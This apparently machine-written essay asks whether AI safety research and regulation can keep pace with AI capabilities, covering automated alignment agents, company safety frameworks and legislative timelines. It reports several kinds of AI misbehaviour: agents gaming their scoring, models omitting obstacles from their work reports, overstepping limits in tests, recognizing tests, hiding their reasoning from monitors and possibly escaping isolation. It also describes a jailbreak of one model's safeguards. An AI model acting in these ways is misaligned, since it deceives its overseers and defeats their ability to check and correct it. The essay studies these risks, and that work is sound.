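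The psychologist Steven Pinker similarly objects that any intelligence is limited because it can get some knowledge only through observation and experiment. In *An Open Letter To Steven Pinker On AI*, Alexander replies that his own argument requires only that models keep getting more intelligent until they surpass people. This reply doesn't fully answer Pinker or Narayanan and Kapoor, because a very intelligent system with no access to anything still has little power.

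A better reply is that an AI may gain access nobody gave it through hacking or persuasion, two of the skills on Irving's list. Starting an AI on unimportant work doesn't help if it behaves well until the stakes are high. Permissions also restrain a system only while companies enforce them, and competition discourages enforcement. Rodriguez points out that OpenAI's rules allow it to relax its safety requirements if a competitor releases a high-risk system without similar ones.

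Narayanan and Kapoor's measures are still useful, because a well-isolated system needs more skill to escape than one with access to a company's whole network. Good deployment controls therefore raise the capability threshold at which AI can resist correction, which gives people more time to develop other safeguards.

### Which work to do early

Some researchers think people learn to make AI safe by working with real systems, so work done too early is wasted. AI's history partly supports them, since researchers who wrote about superintelligence before the rise of large language models couldn't study the systems they now worry about. But useful ideas can also take a long time to find. Yudkowsky's *AGI Ruin* (2022) points out that most neural networks used a complicated component called a sigmoid for decades before researchers adopted a much simpler one that worked better. He says people might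 solve alignment if they had a hundred years and could keep trying, but he expects them to still be using alignment's equivalent of the sigmoid at the critical moment.

In *The Timing of Labour Aimed at Reducing Existential Risk* (2014), the philosopher Toby Ord sorts work by when it is most useful. An hour of work on a specific danger is usually more useful close to the event, because people can see the problem more clearly. Ord called the difficulty of seeing far ahead "nearsightedness". But some kinds of work are more useful early on. Changing the direction of a field is easier while it is small. People who improve their skills or recruit colleagues early benefit for longer. And some research consists of steps that must be done in order, so adding people later can't make up for a late start.

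Ord recommended spending the decade to 2024 mainly on choosing directions, building skills and attracting people, and leaving most research on specific risks until later. Researchers can now test their ideas on frontier models, so nearsightedness, the difficulty of judging far in advance which work will help, is now a weaker reason to wait. The need to do some work in sequence is a stronger reason to hurry, because a project of five year-long experiments, each depending on the last, would finish at the end of 2031 if it began today. Irving told Reed in June that he expected superintelligence in two to three years, though he thought it might take ten or twenty.

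## How fast safety research is advancing

Two or three years might be enough to prepare for superintelligence if safety research is moving quickly, but its progress is much harder to measure than progress in AI itself. Researchers can count the people and papers, and they have shown that AI agents can do some of the work, but they can't say how much is left. AI already helps a great deal with safety research that a computer can score, and much less with research that people have to judge.

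Safety researchers have no equivalent of METR's time horizon. They disagree about which problems they must solve before superintelligence, and they can't test their solutions on a system that doesn't exist yet.

New problems also appear as models improve. Suppose researchers know of 20 problems and solve four a year. They would finish in five years if no new problems appeared, but in 20 years if three appeared each year. These figures are invented, and nobody has real ones. Chen, Wen and Kirchner (2026) point out in *Automated Researchers Can Mitigate Well-characterized Alignment Failures* that some failures are so minor in today's models that nobody has written a test for them, yet they could become dangerous in stronger models.

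### People, papers and money

About 1,100 people worked full time on AI safety in 2025, up from 400 in 2022, according to *AI Safety Field Growth Analysis 2025* (2025). About 600 of them did technical research, and the rest worked on policy, governance and advocacy. The technical group had been growing about 21% a year, doubling every 3.6 years. A reader of the analysis estimated that capability research was growing 30–40% a year. Total staff at the leading AI companies grew two- to threefold, according to figures from Cunningham and colleagues.

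The 21% growth estimate is probably too low. The analysis assumes that every organization has had its present number of safety staff since it was founded, so it counts 30 safety researchers at Google DeepMind in 2010. This inflates the early totals and understates growth. The 2025 total is probably also too low, because the author keeps raising his estimates for past years as he finds people he had missed. One reader estimated that the true number could be 50–100% higher.

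Headcounts also depend on who counts as a safety researcher. The analysis lists 15 technical safety staff at OpenAI, while a March 2026 tally that doesn't define "safety" lists about 200. Even broad counts are small. Olson (2026) wrote in *Anthropic, OpenAI Talk Safety. Headcounts Don’t* that everyone working on AI safety might fit on one transatlantic flight.

Publications have grown much faster than staff. Safety papers made up 0.3% of the papers accepted at the three main machine-learning conferences in 2019 and 8.3% in 2026, according to a count that used a language model to classify nearly 56,000 titles and abstracts. Most of the growth came from researchers outside the dedicated safety organizations. But few of the papers deal with the dangers that prompt the strongest warnings. Of the 2,328 safety papers, 657 were about interpretability, the study of what happens inside a model, and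 only 34 were about AI that schemes or deceives. The count excludes a lot of safety research, which often appears only in reports and blog posts.

Philanthropic funders gave roughly half a billion dollars to AI safety in 2025 and may give more than three times as much in 2026, though these estimates are rough and count some money twice. Stanford HAI's *AI Index Report 2026* puts private AI investment in the United States at $285.9 billion in 2025, about 500 times the philanthropic total for that year. This comparison excludes AI companies' own spending on safety, which could be more than philanthropists give.

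More money won't quickly produce experienced researchers. Training fellowships expect 2,000 to 2,500 graduates in 2026, several times the number of technical researchers in the 2025 count, but the field is short of senior people to supervise them.

### AI agents as alignment researchers

AI agents could ease that shortage. In *Automated Weak-to-Strong Researcher*, Wen, Qiu and colleagues built agents that beat human researchers on the open problem of training a strong model with only a weaker one to supervise it. People will face the same problem if they have to supervise AI smarter than they are.

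In August 2026, Chen and colleagues had AI agents try to fix ten model failures that researchers can already measure, including deception, sycophancy (giving in to a user's mistaken beliefs) and compliance with disguised harmful requests. Five agents worked on each failure in parallel for up to 48 hours. In each round, an agent read the earlier results, proposed a training method, spent about half an hour applying it to a small open model, and received a score.

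For each test, the score was the share of the possible improvement that the method achieved:

(new score − starting score) / (perfect score − starting score).

A model that goes from 40% to 85% has closed three-quarters of the gap to 100%. An agent's overall score was the geometric mean of the shares closed on three to five tests. Closing 80%, 50% and 20% of three gaps gives 43%, but failing to improve on even one test gives zero, so an agent couldn't succeed by concentrating on the easiest test. The researchers also rejected methods that made the model significantly worse at general knowledge, mathematics or following instructions.

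The agents reduced all ten failures. Their best methods also worked on tests the agents had never seen and on models up to 4.7 times larger. Twenty-eight researchers, with an average of 2.5 years in AI safety, each spent up to eight hours developing ideas for seven of the failures. The agents surpassed the best human idea on all seven, after an average of 6.4 hours. On deception, the agents closed 85% of the gap, while people's ideas closed 20%, according to Anthropic.

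The comparison favored the agents because the people could not test and revise their ideas. The agents' result is also the best of about 150 attempts, some of which will have been lucky. If 150 equally good methods had scores that varied by chance with a standard deviation of three points, the top score would be about eight points too high. Luck of that size can't explain a 65-point lead, but the chance to revise might explain much of it. More surprisingly, agents given a human idea to start from did no better than agents that chose their own.

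Each agent also cost only about $4 an hour to run, not counting the chips for training, while the researchers were paid $150 an hour. At that rate, it would cost about $5 million for agents to work as many hours as 600 people work in a year.

In another experiment, closer to what companies would need, Claude Sonnet 5 had to align an early version of Claude Opus 4.8, a slightly stronger model. After about 60 hours and more than 50 attempts, it raised the model's alignment score to 65%, compared with 72% for the version Anthropic released after its full alignment training. But the early version had already had some alignment training, and the score covered only the ten chosen failures.

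Chen and colleagues caught the agents cheating in 39 of 1,601 attempts. Usually an agent resubmitted the same method in case it scored higher by chance. None of the cheats produced a reported result, but these agents made little effort to avoid detection, and one that tried harder might tamper with the scoring.

### Research that a computer cannot score

The agents could improve quickly because every attempt got a score within hours. Much safety research has no such score, and people have to decide which projects are worth doing. Baig, Joren and Benton (2026) tested whether models can make that decision in *TASTE*. They had a model write research proposals, asked experienced safety researchers to rate them, and then asked models to pick the better proposal in each of 92 pairs.

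The best model, Claude Fable 5, agreed with the researchers on 60% of the pairs. Guessing would give 50%, and with so few pairs the margin of error is about ten points, so this result is hard to tell from chance. Other researchers would have agreed with the ratings on an estimated 77% of the pairs. Claude Opus 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol scored near chance, although both were among the best models on general tests of AI agents.

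The human figure is less impressive than it looks, because researchers agreed on only 53% of comparisons before they discussed the proposals. Agreement rose to 68% after discussion, counting only the judgments they felt strongly about, and to 77% when Baig and colleagues also dropped pairs with similar ratings. No one knows whether the preferred proposals would have produced better research. TASTE shows that models don't share experts' judgment, but also that experts often disagree with each other.

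### Safety from one model to the next

OpenAI's recent models have not always behaved at least as well as their predecessors, as they should if safety research were keeping up. OpenAI found that GPT-5.6 went beyond what users intended more often than GPT-5.5 did. GPT-6 Astra, released in September, looked much better. OpenAI reported that on a test modelled on the Hugging Face break-in, GPT-5.6 Sol overstepped its limits in 48% of runs without safeguards, and Astra in none.

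In other tests, however, the UK AI Security Institute found Astra more likely than two earlier models to carry out unauthorized attacks in simulations, according to Mint's *OpenAI pauses GPT-6.1 Astra release over safety concerns*. Six days after the release, OpenAI added a caution to its *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) that observing no failures does not establish reliability. For example, zero failures in 100 runs would still be compatible with a true failure rate of about 3%.

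OpenAI shelved GPT-6.1 Astra after internal tests showed it was more deceptive than its predecessor and more likely to exceed its instructions, according to Rai (2026), in *OpenAI shelves next-gen GPT-6.1 Astra model release over safety concerns*. The model had become less likely to give up on hard tasks, which can make an agent more useful but also less safe. Mint reports that OpenAI had to weigh this persistence against the risk of unauthorized actions.

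GPT-6.2 Astra, released in November, scored about the same as GPT-6 Astra on most alignment tests but more often failed to mention obstacles in reports on its work, according to the system card quoted in Mowshowitz's *GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol*. On a test of multistep professional work, however, it beat GPT-6 Astra by 5.2 points and cost less than a third as much to run, according to OpenAI's *Introducing GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol*.

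Safeguards against misuse have improved more clearly. In December 2025 the UK AI Security Institute reported that its experts had needed about ten minutes to get past one model's safeguards against biological misuse, and more than seven hours for a model released six months later. But the institute found weaknesses in every system it tested. Progress can also reverse. OpenAI had to adjust GPT-6.2 before release because it had become less resistant to attempts to bypass its safeguards. The 2026 International AI Safety Report, written by more than 100 experts led by Yoshua Bengio, similarly concluded that technical safeguards are improving but still have significant limitations.

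### Models that recognize tests

All these comparisons assume that a model behaves the same in tests as in real use, but that assumption is getting weaker. The International AI Safety Report found that models had become more likely to distinguish tests from real use, which means dangerous abilities could go unnoticed before release. GPT-6 Astra already recognized many tests, and GPT-6.2 Astra showed more signs of doing so.

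Suppose a model misbehaves in 10% of real tasks, recognizes half of all tests, and always behaves well when it does. Testers will measure a rate of 5%. If its successor recognizes 90% of tests, they will measure 1%, although its real behaviour hasn't changed. More generally,

measured rate = real rate × (1 − share of tests recognized).

An unchanged score can hide a decline. If the measured rate of bad behavior stays at 5% while recognition of tests rises from 50% to 75%, the real rate has doubled from 10% to 20%. Mowshowitz argues along these lines that GPT-6.2's similar scores mean OpenAI is losing ground. His conclusion depends on how models react when they recognize a test, because a model that treats the test as a harmless game might behave worse in it than in real use.

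Developers can also read the reasoning a model writes before it acts, which may reveal intentions that its behaviour doesn't. This evidence is weakening too. OpenAI found that GPT-6 Astra could sometimes hide its reasoning from monitors, mostly when testers told it to, and GPT-6.2 Astra is better at this in some tests. OpenAI's monitors can still detect certain sabotage or escape attempts when given both the reasoning and the actions. In September, OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, said that "progress in intelligence does not guarantee progress in alignment" (Greg Bensinger, *OpenAI launches Astra, its most advanced AI model yet*, 2026).

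### Whether safety research can keep pace

Even if AI doubles the speed of capability research, people can still finish the safeguards in time, provided safety research speeds up enough too. Anthropic raised this possibility in *Automated Alignment Researchers* (2026), asking whether models can help alignment researchers as much as they help AI developers.

Let w be the years until AI crosses a threshold at the old pace, and l the years of safety work still needed at the old pace. If AI multiplies the speed of capability research by c and of safety research by s, the safeguard is ready in time only if

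w/c > l/s.

If a capability threshold is six years away at the old pace of research and a safeguard needs five years of work, people finish the safeguard a year early. If AI doubles the speed of both capability and safety research, the threshold is three years away and the safeguard takes two and a half, so they finish six months early. If AI doubles only the speed of capability research, they finish two years late.

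The August experiments are the best evidence that safety research can keep up with capability research. Agents found good methods within hours, at a small fraction of the cost of human labour, and a weaker model largely aligned a stronger one. Capability research also has bottlenecks. METR found that AI can't yet make the most important contributions to model training without people. Researchers can also make some vague safety problems measurable by writing tests for them, then leave agents to search for methods, as Chen and colleagues propose.

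But writing good tests is hard for AI, as METR's November update showed. Safety experiments may also become slower. The agents could try about 150 methods because each took only half an hour of training. If a failure appeared only after an agent had worked for two days, the same five agents would need about 60 days to try as many methods. According to the study, alignment may therefore improve more slowly than capability, where feedback is easier to get.

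*Automated alignment is harder than you think* (Bowkis, Buhl, Irving and colleagues, 2026) describes a more serious problem, in which AI systems doing honest research could produce convincing work with mistakes that neither people nor other AI systems notice. Developers would then believe that the safeguard was finished and go ahead with the next model. The paper sets aside sabotage by AI, as well as the failure to find any solution, which people would at least know about.

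AI can speed up safety research with checkable results more than other safety research. Suppose half of the five years of safety work has checkable results, and AI makes that half four times as fast but leaves the other half unchanged. The work would then take about three years and six weeks, so people would finish just after a threshold that is now three years away. If capability research instead went two and a half times as fast, the threshold would be 2.4 years away. The half of the safety work that AI can't speed up takes 2.5 years, so people would be late even if AI did the rest instantly.

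On present evidence, this uneven speed-up looks more likely than an equal one. All the agents' successes were on problems with scores, and TASTE suggests that models can't yet replace experts on problems without scores. But nobody has measured the overall speed-up in safety research as METR did for capability research at Anthropic, so the ratio of s to c is unknown.

To make the hard part of safety research easier to measure, Chen and colleagues suggest training a model to predict which new failures will appear in the next generation of AI. The model would use only what developers knew about earlier generations, and researchers would check its predictions against the failures developers later found. If the predictions proved accurate, developers could start working on a failure before building the model that has it.

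## How fast governments and companies put safeguards in place

A finished safeguard protects people only once companies use it, and some companies may not use it unless a government requires them to. Governments have usually taken years to impose such requirements, although in June 2026 the US government forced a frontier model off the market three days after its release. Companies can act within weeks, but most of their promises to do so are voluntary.

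### The pacing problem

Technology tends to change faster than the laws and institutions that govern it, which legal scholars call the pacing problem. Larry Downes wrote in *The Laws of Disruption* (2009) that technology changes exponentially, while social, economic and legal systems change in small steps. Gary Marchant, who co-edited a 2011 book on the problem, attributed the gap to legislators writing laws as if a technology would stay the same, and to legislatures, agencies and courts becoming slower to act.

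Amodei writes that AI can go from an amusing toy to "a country of geniuses in a datacenter" in the several years Congress can take to pass a law. But governments vary enormously in how fast they act, as their responses to three older technologies show.

Safeguards for nuclear weapons took longest. In June 1945, physicists working on the atomic bomb warned in the Franck Report that using it without notice would start an arms race, and they called for international control. The Non-Proliferation Treaty opened for signature in July 1968, 23 years later. By then five countries had tested nuclear weapons, and the treaty let all five keep them.

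Biologists were much quicker with recombinant DNA, the technique of joining genes from different organisms. In July 1974 a committee led by the biochemist Paul Berg asked colleagues to stop certain experiments until they understood the hazards. Researchers complied, and the following February they met at Asilomar in California to discuss precautions. The US National Institutes of Health (NIH) issued guidelines in June 1976, 23 months after the committee's request. The guidelines bound only laboratories that took NIH money, but most of the relevant American laboratories did.

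The response to ozone depletion falls in between. Mario Molina and Sherwood Rowland warned in June 1974 that chlorofluorocarbons (CFCs), used in spray cans and refrigerators, would destroy the ozone layer. Governments signed the Montreal Protocol, which limits these chemicals, 13 years later, in September 1987. Most of that time passed before anyone had seen serious damage. After British scientists reported a hole in the ozone layer over Antarctica in May 1985, governments took only 28 months to sign the treaty.

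Visible damage helped in the nuclear case too. The United States, Britain and the Soviet Union agreed to a partial test ban ten months after the Cuban Missile Crisis. Safeguards also come faster when few people have to agree and somebody already has power over them. The NIH could withhold the biologists' grants. A handful of chemical companies made most of the world's CFCs, and the largest, DuPont, supported limits in 1986, when it expected to be able to sell substitutes. The biologists also stopped the risky experiments while they worked out the rules, so the hazard could not grow in the meantime.

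Only a few companies build frontier AI models, just as only a few made CFCs. But the rivalry between the United States and China is more like the one over nuclear weapons, and AI companies, unlike CFC producers, have no substitute product to sell.

### How long AI laws have taken

The European Commission proposed the EU's AI Act in April 2021. The law entered into force in August 2024, and its duties for high-risk systems, such as software that screens job applicants, were to apply two years later. The technical standards companies needed to comply weren't ready, so the EU postponed the first of these duties to December 2027 and others to August 2028, as The National Law Review reported in July. The first high-risk duties will therefore apply 80 months after the proposal, with half that time spent writing the law and half preparing to apply it. If AI's time horizon (the length of tasks it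 can complete, measured by how long they take a person) doubles every seven months, it doubles about eleven times in that period, enough to go from one minute to more than a working week.

Eighty months overstates the delay for frontier models, though. The 2021 proposal had no rules for general-purpose models, and legislators added them during the negotiations. Those rules began to apply in August 2025, 52 months after the proposal. They require developers of the most powerful models to assess and reduce severe risks and to report serious incidents. The EU can also change its rules quickly when the change reduces the burden on companies. The Commission proposed postponing the high-risk duties in November 2025, and the postponement became law eight months later.

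American states have moved faster. California's legislature took up SB 1047 in February 2024, and the governor vetoed it that September. The bill that grew out of it, SB 53, is less strict. Since January 2026, it has required large frontier developers to publish safety frameworks, protect whistleblowers and report critical safety incidents within 15 days. New York's RAISE Act takes effect on 1 January 2027. It covers developers with more than $500 million in annual revenue, gives them 72 hours to report an incident, and carries fines of up to $1 million for a first violation, according to the news site The Paypers. Illinois's SB 315, which the governor signed in July 2026, also takes effect at the start of 2027. From 2028, large developers there will have to get an independent audit every year, which no other state requires, according to the law firm Morrison Foerster.

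| Case | Start | Rule | Months | Doublings of AI's time horizon in that time, at seven months each |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nuclear weapons | Franck Report, June 1945 | Non-Proliferation Treaty opens for signature, July 1968 | 277 | 40 |
| Ozone layer | Scientific warning, June 1974 | Montreal Protocol signed, September 1987 | 159 | 23 |
| EU AI Act, high-risk systems | Proposal, April 2021 | First duties apply, December 2027 | 80 | 11 |
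| EU AI Act, general-purpose models | Proposal, April 2021 | Duties apply, August 2025 | 52 | 7 |
| Recombinant DNA | Call for a moratorium, July 1974 | NIH guidelines, June 1976 | 23 | 3 |
| California | SB 1047 introduced, February 2024 | SB 53 takes effect, January 2026 | 23 | 3 |
| New York | RAISE Act introduced, March 2025 | RAISE Act takes effect, January 2027 | 22 | 3 |

The table makes the AI laws look faster by comparison, because it counts from a bill for those laws but from a warning for the older ones. Bengio warned the Senate in July 2023. More than three years later, the federal scheme for testing frontier models before release, which President Trump ordered in June 2026, is still voluntary. Every figure in the last column would also be nearly twice as large at the faster doubling time of about four months.

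The state laws came quickly partly because they require little that companies weren't already doing. GovAI's *Anthropic’s RSP v3.0* describes the companies' own safety frameworks as a foundation for the laws in California, New York and the EU. Amodei, whose company supported all three state laws, calls them transparency laws and now wants binding ones. Under his proposal, qualified outsiders would have to test the most powerful models, and the government could block a release. Such a law would need testers, standards for passing, and a way to appeal. It would probably take longer than 23 months, judging by how long the EU has needed to prepare its technical standards.

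### The June 2026 halt

Anthropic released Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5, two versions of the same underlying model, on Tuesday 9 June. Fable had strong safeguards and was available to everyone, while Mythos had fewer and went only to selected partners for defensive security work. At 5:21 p.m. that Friday, Anthropic received a US government order to deny access to both models to all foreign nationals, including its own foreign employees. According to the company's statement, quoted in Willison's *Statement on the US government directive* (2026), the letter gave no details of the security concern. Anthropic had no reliable way to check its users' nationality, so it switched both models off for everyone that day. Bloomberg's *Anthropic Shuts Down Mythos Access After Sweeping US Order* (2026) calls the order unprecedented and cites a US official who confirmed that the Commerce Department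 had sent it.

A report from Amazon led to the controls. Its researchers had bypassed Fable's safeguards and got the model to identify software vulnerabilities and, in one case, to write code that exploited one. Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) explains that weaker models already on sale, including one from a Chinese company, could find the same vulnerabilities, and that every model Anthropic tested could produce the same exploit. Anthropic trained a new filter that blocks Amazon's technique more than 99% of the time but also blocks more harmless programming requests than before. The government let some US organizations use Mythos again on 26 June and lifted the controls on 30 June. Fable returned the next day, after a 19-day absence.

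The Commerce Department could act this quickly because it didn't have to wait for Congress to pass a new law. HEAL Security's *U.S. Commerce Dept Imposes Export Controls on Anthropic’s Claude Mythos 5* traces the department's authority to the Export Control Reform Act of 2018. Congress passed that law with other technologies in mind. The department used an "is-informed" letter, which tells a single company that it needs an export licence. Jeffrey Kessler, the official in charge of export controls, told a House committee in July that such a letter doesn't necessarily need the review by other departments that a licence application gets, according to S&P Global (2026).

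The threat of another letter now backs the voluntary testing scheme. When a congressman asked what would make the next company cooperate, Kessler said that companies know the government has tools to limit the spread of their models. NDTV Profit's *US Lifts Export Controls On Anthropic's Claude Fable 5 And Mythos 5* (2026) reports that OpenAI had already restricted its release of GPT-5.6 to a small group of partners at the government's request, though OpenAI said such oversight shouldn't become the long-term default.

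The halt was a weak safeguard against losing control of AI, because it restricted who could use a finished model but did not order Anthropic to stop training new ones. It may also have had the wrong aim. Zvi Mowshowitz, in *AI #173*, argued on the seventh day that the government was demanding the impossible, because a model that can repair insecure code must be able to recognize what is insecure about it. Anthropic was able to block one technique with its new filter without giving up the model's ability to program, but the filter also blocks more harmless requests, which is the drawback he had in mind. There was also no agreed way to judge how serious the flaw was, or what would justify stopping the model or starting it again. Anthropic, Amazon, Microsoft and Google started to draft a common severity scale only after the order.

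### Company frameworks

The leading companies have tried to solve the timing problem by promising to have specified safeguards in place if a model reaches a specified level of ability. Anthropic published the first such policy, its Responsible Scaling Policy, in September 2023. It sorts models into AI Safety Levels, starting with ASL-1 for models that pose no real risk of catastrophe, and Anthropic promised to pause if it couldn't put the next level's safeguards in place in time. OpenAI followed within months. Under its *Preparedness Framework*, a model with "High" capability needs adequate safeguards before release, and one with "Critical" capability needs them during development as well. Both companies thus promised to lengthen the window (W in the inequality W > L) if their safeguards were running late.

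The promises worked at the lower levels. Anthropic (2026) wrote in its February review that the policy had pushed it to build better filters to block help with chemical and biological weapons. The company switched on its ASL-3 safeguards as a precaution in May 2025, 20 months after publishing the policy and before it was sure its models needed them. Other companies copied some of these measures.

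The scheme ran into trouble at its higher levels. Anthropic had expected that a model would clearly cross a threshold, and that this would persuade other companies and governments to act. Instead, its models passed quick tests of biological knowledge, which meant the company couldn't make a strong case that they were safe but didn't prove that they were dangerous. The company supported a long laboratory trial to find out, but the results were ambiguous, and stronger models are available by the time such studies finish. Some of the safeguards were also more than one company could achieve alone. Anthropic cites a RAND report that describes the security needed to stop the most capable states from stealing a model as "currently not possible".

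On 24 February 2026 Anthropic removed its commitment to pause, arguing that the world could become less safe if careful developers stopped while less careful ones carried on (Duffy and Eadicicco, 2026, *Anthropic ditches its core safety promise*). It replaced the commitment with public goals on which it grades itself, regular risk reports, and outside review of those reports in some circumstances. A later revision adds that Anthropic may pause whenever it sees fit, which it could already do. The old commitment mattered because it applied when pausing would be expensive, and Anthropic withdrew it before reaching the levels at which pausing was most likely to be expensive.

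The first important test of the new policy came in November. One of its thresholds is AI that doubles the pace at which AI capabilities improve. On 10 November Anthropic told investors that it had met this threshold, based on the models it expects and its overall rate of progress rather than its current models. Zinner (2026), in *Derived from Lagging Indicators*, points out that according to a document dated one day earlier, Claude Mythos 5.2, the company's newest released model, had not met it. The two statements are compatible because they describe different things, the company's research and a single model. An early warning also has to be based on future models, although METR thought that July's models might already have crossed the threshold.

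The declaration did not oblige Anthropic to stop training, because the company's policy no longer requires this. Five days earlier, in a statement that ETV Bharat reproduces, McCandlish had promised new safety and security measures and a report on where the company stands against its policy. Under an earlier version of the policy, once models crossed a related threshold for automating research, Anthropic would also have had to describe the main risks from models with goals of their own and explain how it had dealt with them.

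OpenAI's promise had more effect, but the safeguards came late. On 7 August the company announced that it could not rule out Critical hacking ability in Astra, a model still in development, and that it was pausing internal work with Astra that didn't meet stricter security rules (OpenAI's *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* (2026)). The framework required adequate safeguards during development, so they should have been in place already. Eleven days later, many Astra workloads were still on hold because they didn't meet the new standard. OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026) also discloses that the company had not previously monitored every training run in which models could use tools.

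OpenAI did slow down, however. It stopped one kind of training on its latest models for two weeks after the Hugging Face break-in and held back its largest planned run for longer. Monitoring now uses about a fifth as much computing power as running the monitored models, a real burden for a company short of chips. The large run restarted on 28 August, and on 1 September OpenAI's *Path to Astra* (2026) confirmed that Astra had reached the Critical level and judged its safeguards sufficient for release. OpenAI thus put isolation and monitoring in place within weeks, far less time than any law in the table took. But these are engineering measures that OpenAI knew how to build. If a threshold had required solving an open problem in alignment, OpenAI would have had to wait much longer, or would have been tempted to revise the threshold.

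The Financial Times reported in August that OpenAI had disbanded its Preparedness team, which assessed catastrophic risks, at the end of July and divided its work among other teams, according to The Next Web's *OpenAI split up the team that assessed catastrophic model risks* (2026). OpenAI told Engadget, "We have not disbanded the Preparedness team," according to *OpenAI denies disbanding its preparedness team* (2026), which adds that the company's head of safety had recently left. Outsiders can't tell which account is more accurate. OpenAI continued to use the framework, applying it to Astra in the following weeks.

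### Whether rules can come too early

Some people think slow regulation is good. Amodei recalls that in 2023 and 2024 Anthropic could see that AI might one day help to make biological weapons or act on its own, but not what form the dangers would take or how to test for them. A law written then might have imposed pointless duties on companies and missed the worst risks, which is one half of Collingridge's dilemma. The first draft of the EU's AI Act, which didn't cover general-purpose models, supports his view. So do the NIH guidelines on recombinant DNA, which the agency began to relax within three years because the experiments turned out to be safer than biologists had feared.

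A sensible rule can go out of date as training becomes more efficient. SB 53 covers models trained with more than 10²⁶ operations. Ho and colleagues estimate that the compute needed for a given level of ability falls sixfold a year. If that continues, in two years a developer could match a model trained at that limit with less than 3 × 10²⁴ operations, and the law would not cover the new model.

Hasty rules can also protect the companies that are already ahead. A $5 million audit takes 1% of the revenue of a company that earns $500 million, but half the revenue of one that earns $10 million. The state laws exempt small companies from most duties for this reason, but large companies also have the staff to help write the rules. Anthropic circulated a draft federal bill this autumn that would have overridden significant parts of state law. Nathan Calvin, of the advocacy group Encode, complained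 that it would make it enormously hard for the government to block a model. Zvi Mowshowitz, in *Anthropic Versus Anthropic*, did not think the bill was clearly better than passing nothing. But an industry's self-interest doesn't always spoil a rule. The Montreal Protocol worked even though DuPont expected to profit from substitutes for CFCs.

Amodei thinks the time for waiting is over. In his view, Claude Mythos Preview, whose hacking skills alarmed governments this spring, proved that the risks are real, and even the early official responses are at least a year behind the technology. His argument is persuasive for hacking, where regulators can now test for the danger they are regulating, but less so for loss of control, where the most important evidence may come too late to use.

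Governments can establish their powers early and fill in the details later. The Montreal Protocol let its members tighten the limits on listed chemicals by a vote, without negotiating a new treaty. The first version would only have halved CFC use by the end of the century, but in 1990 the members replaced that target with a complete phase-out. For AI, the slow parts are founding an agency, hiring people who can test a frontier model and giving them legal access to it. Governments can do all of this without knowing exactly which ability will prove dangerous. California has taken a small step in this direction by having a state agency recommend updates to SB 53's definitions every year.

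Broad powers are also easier to misuse. Gregory Meeks, the senior Democrat on the House committee that questioned Kessler, objected that the government increasingly makes policy through private letters to individual companies instead of rules that apply to all of them. Anthropic accepts that the government should be able to block unsafe releases, but wants a transparent process based on technical facts. Courts and published standards would provide such a process, but they would also make it harder to stop a model in three days.

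## Calculating the window, and proposals to lengthen it

Governments and companies can gain time by slowing AI development as well as by speeding up work on safeguards. The time they need depends on how far away a capability threshold is, how much safety work remains, and how much AI speeds up capability research and safety research.

Suppose that at the old pace of research, AI would cross a threshold in four years and the safeguards would take three, so people would finish a year early. If AI doubles the pace of capability research but doesn't speed up safety research, AI crosses the threshold in two years and people finish a year late. If AI also makes safety research one and a half times as fast, the safeguards take two years, and people finish just as AI reaches the threshold.

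| Speed of capability research | Speed of safety research | Months to threshold | Months of safety work | Months to spare |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 48 | 36 | 12 |
| 1.3 | 1 | 37 | 36 | 1 |
| 2 | 1 | 24 | 36 | −12 |
| 2 | 1.5 | 24 | 24 | 0 |
| 2 | 2 | 24 | 18 | 6 |
| 3 | 1.5 | 16 | 24 | −8 |
| 3 | 2.25 | 16 | 16 | 0 |

Rearranged, the condition for finishing in time (w/c > l/s) becomes

s/c > l/w.

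In the example, the years of safety work divided by the years to the threshold (l/w) is 3/4, so safety research has to speed up at least three-quarters as much as capability research. Whether people finish in time depends on the ratio of the two speed-ups, but the time to spare also depends on their size. Doubling both leaves six months to spare, and tripling both leaves four months.

At the low end of METR's range for Anthropic, a speed-up of 1.3, people in the example finish a month early even if AI doesn't speed up safety research. At the high end, a speed-up of 3, safety research has to go 2.25 times as fast to finish in time.

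The required ratio between the speedups in safety and capability research depends on how far away the threshold is and how much work the safeguards need. If the threshold were six years away at the old pace, safety research could stay at its old speed while capability research doubled. If the safeguards needed five years of work and the threshold were four years away, safety research would have to speed up more than capability research.

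Equal speed-ups can also fail if part of the work on safeguards takes a fixed time. Suppose passing a law and hiring inspectors takes six months of the three years, and AI doesn't speed that up. If AI doubles the speed of everything else, people finish the safeguards three months before AI crosses the threshold. If it quadruples the speed, AI crosses the threshold in 12 months, but the safeguards take 13.5.

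A pause lengthens the window by the length of the pause. In the case where people finish a year late, a one-year pause is enough, provided safety work continues at full speed. If researchers can do only half as much without newer models to study, the pause has to last two years. Companies could instead limit capability research to four-thirds of its old pace.

### A climb that gets faster

These sums treat each speed-up as constant, but every better model can speed up work on the next. *Risk Ceilings and Development Deadlines* (Gan, 2026), by an economist at Texas A&M University, models a company whose computing power doubles every six months. At full speed the company gives half of it to capability research, 5% to safety research and the rest to customers. Capability, F, runs from 0, when AI fully automates software engineering, to 1, when AI beats top experts at virtually all mental work.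 It rises at the rate

φ(F) × √(xK),

where K is the company's computing power, x is the share it gives to capability research, and φ(F) is how productive research is with a model of capability F. Because of the square root, quadrupling research compute only doubles the pace. Gan assumes that φ grows tenfold between F = 0 and F = 1.

The climb takes 18 months at full speed, a figure Gan borrows from the AI Futures Project. Computing power grows eightfold in that time, which makes research about 2.8 times as fast. Better models speed it up another tenfold, so research ends up 28 times as fast as it began. After 12 months AI has covered less than 30% of the climb. It reaches the halfway point after 15 months and covers the second half in the last three. Someone who judged the remaining time from the first year's progress would badly overestimate it.

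### When a delay helps most

AI Futures Project's *How to pace the US frontier*, a set of proposals from August 2026, argues for slowing down late in the climb toward superintelligence, when AI advances fastest and is most dangerous. It also argues that late delays are worth more because smarter AI can help with alignment and governance during them. A fixed limit on research compute adds most of its delay early, when delay is worth less. In Gan's model, cutting capability research from 50% of compute to 7.7% lengthens the climb from 18 months to 30. By his formulas, about 11 of the 12 extra months fall in the first half of the climb.

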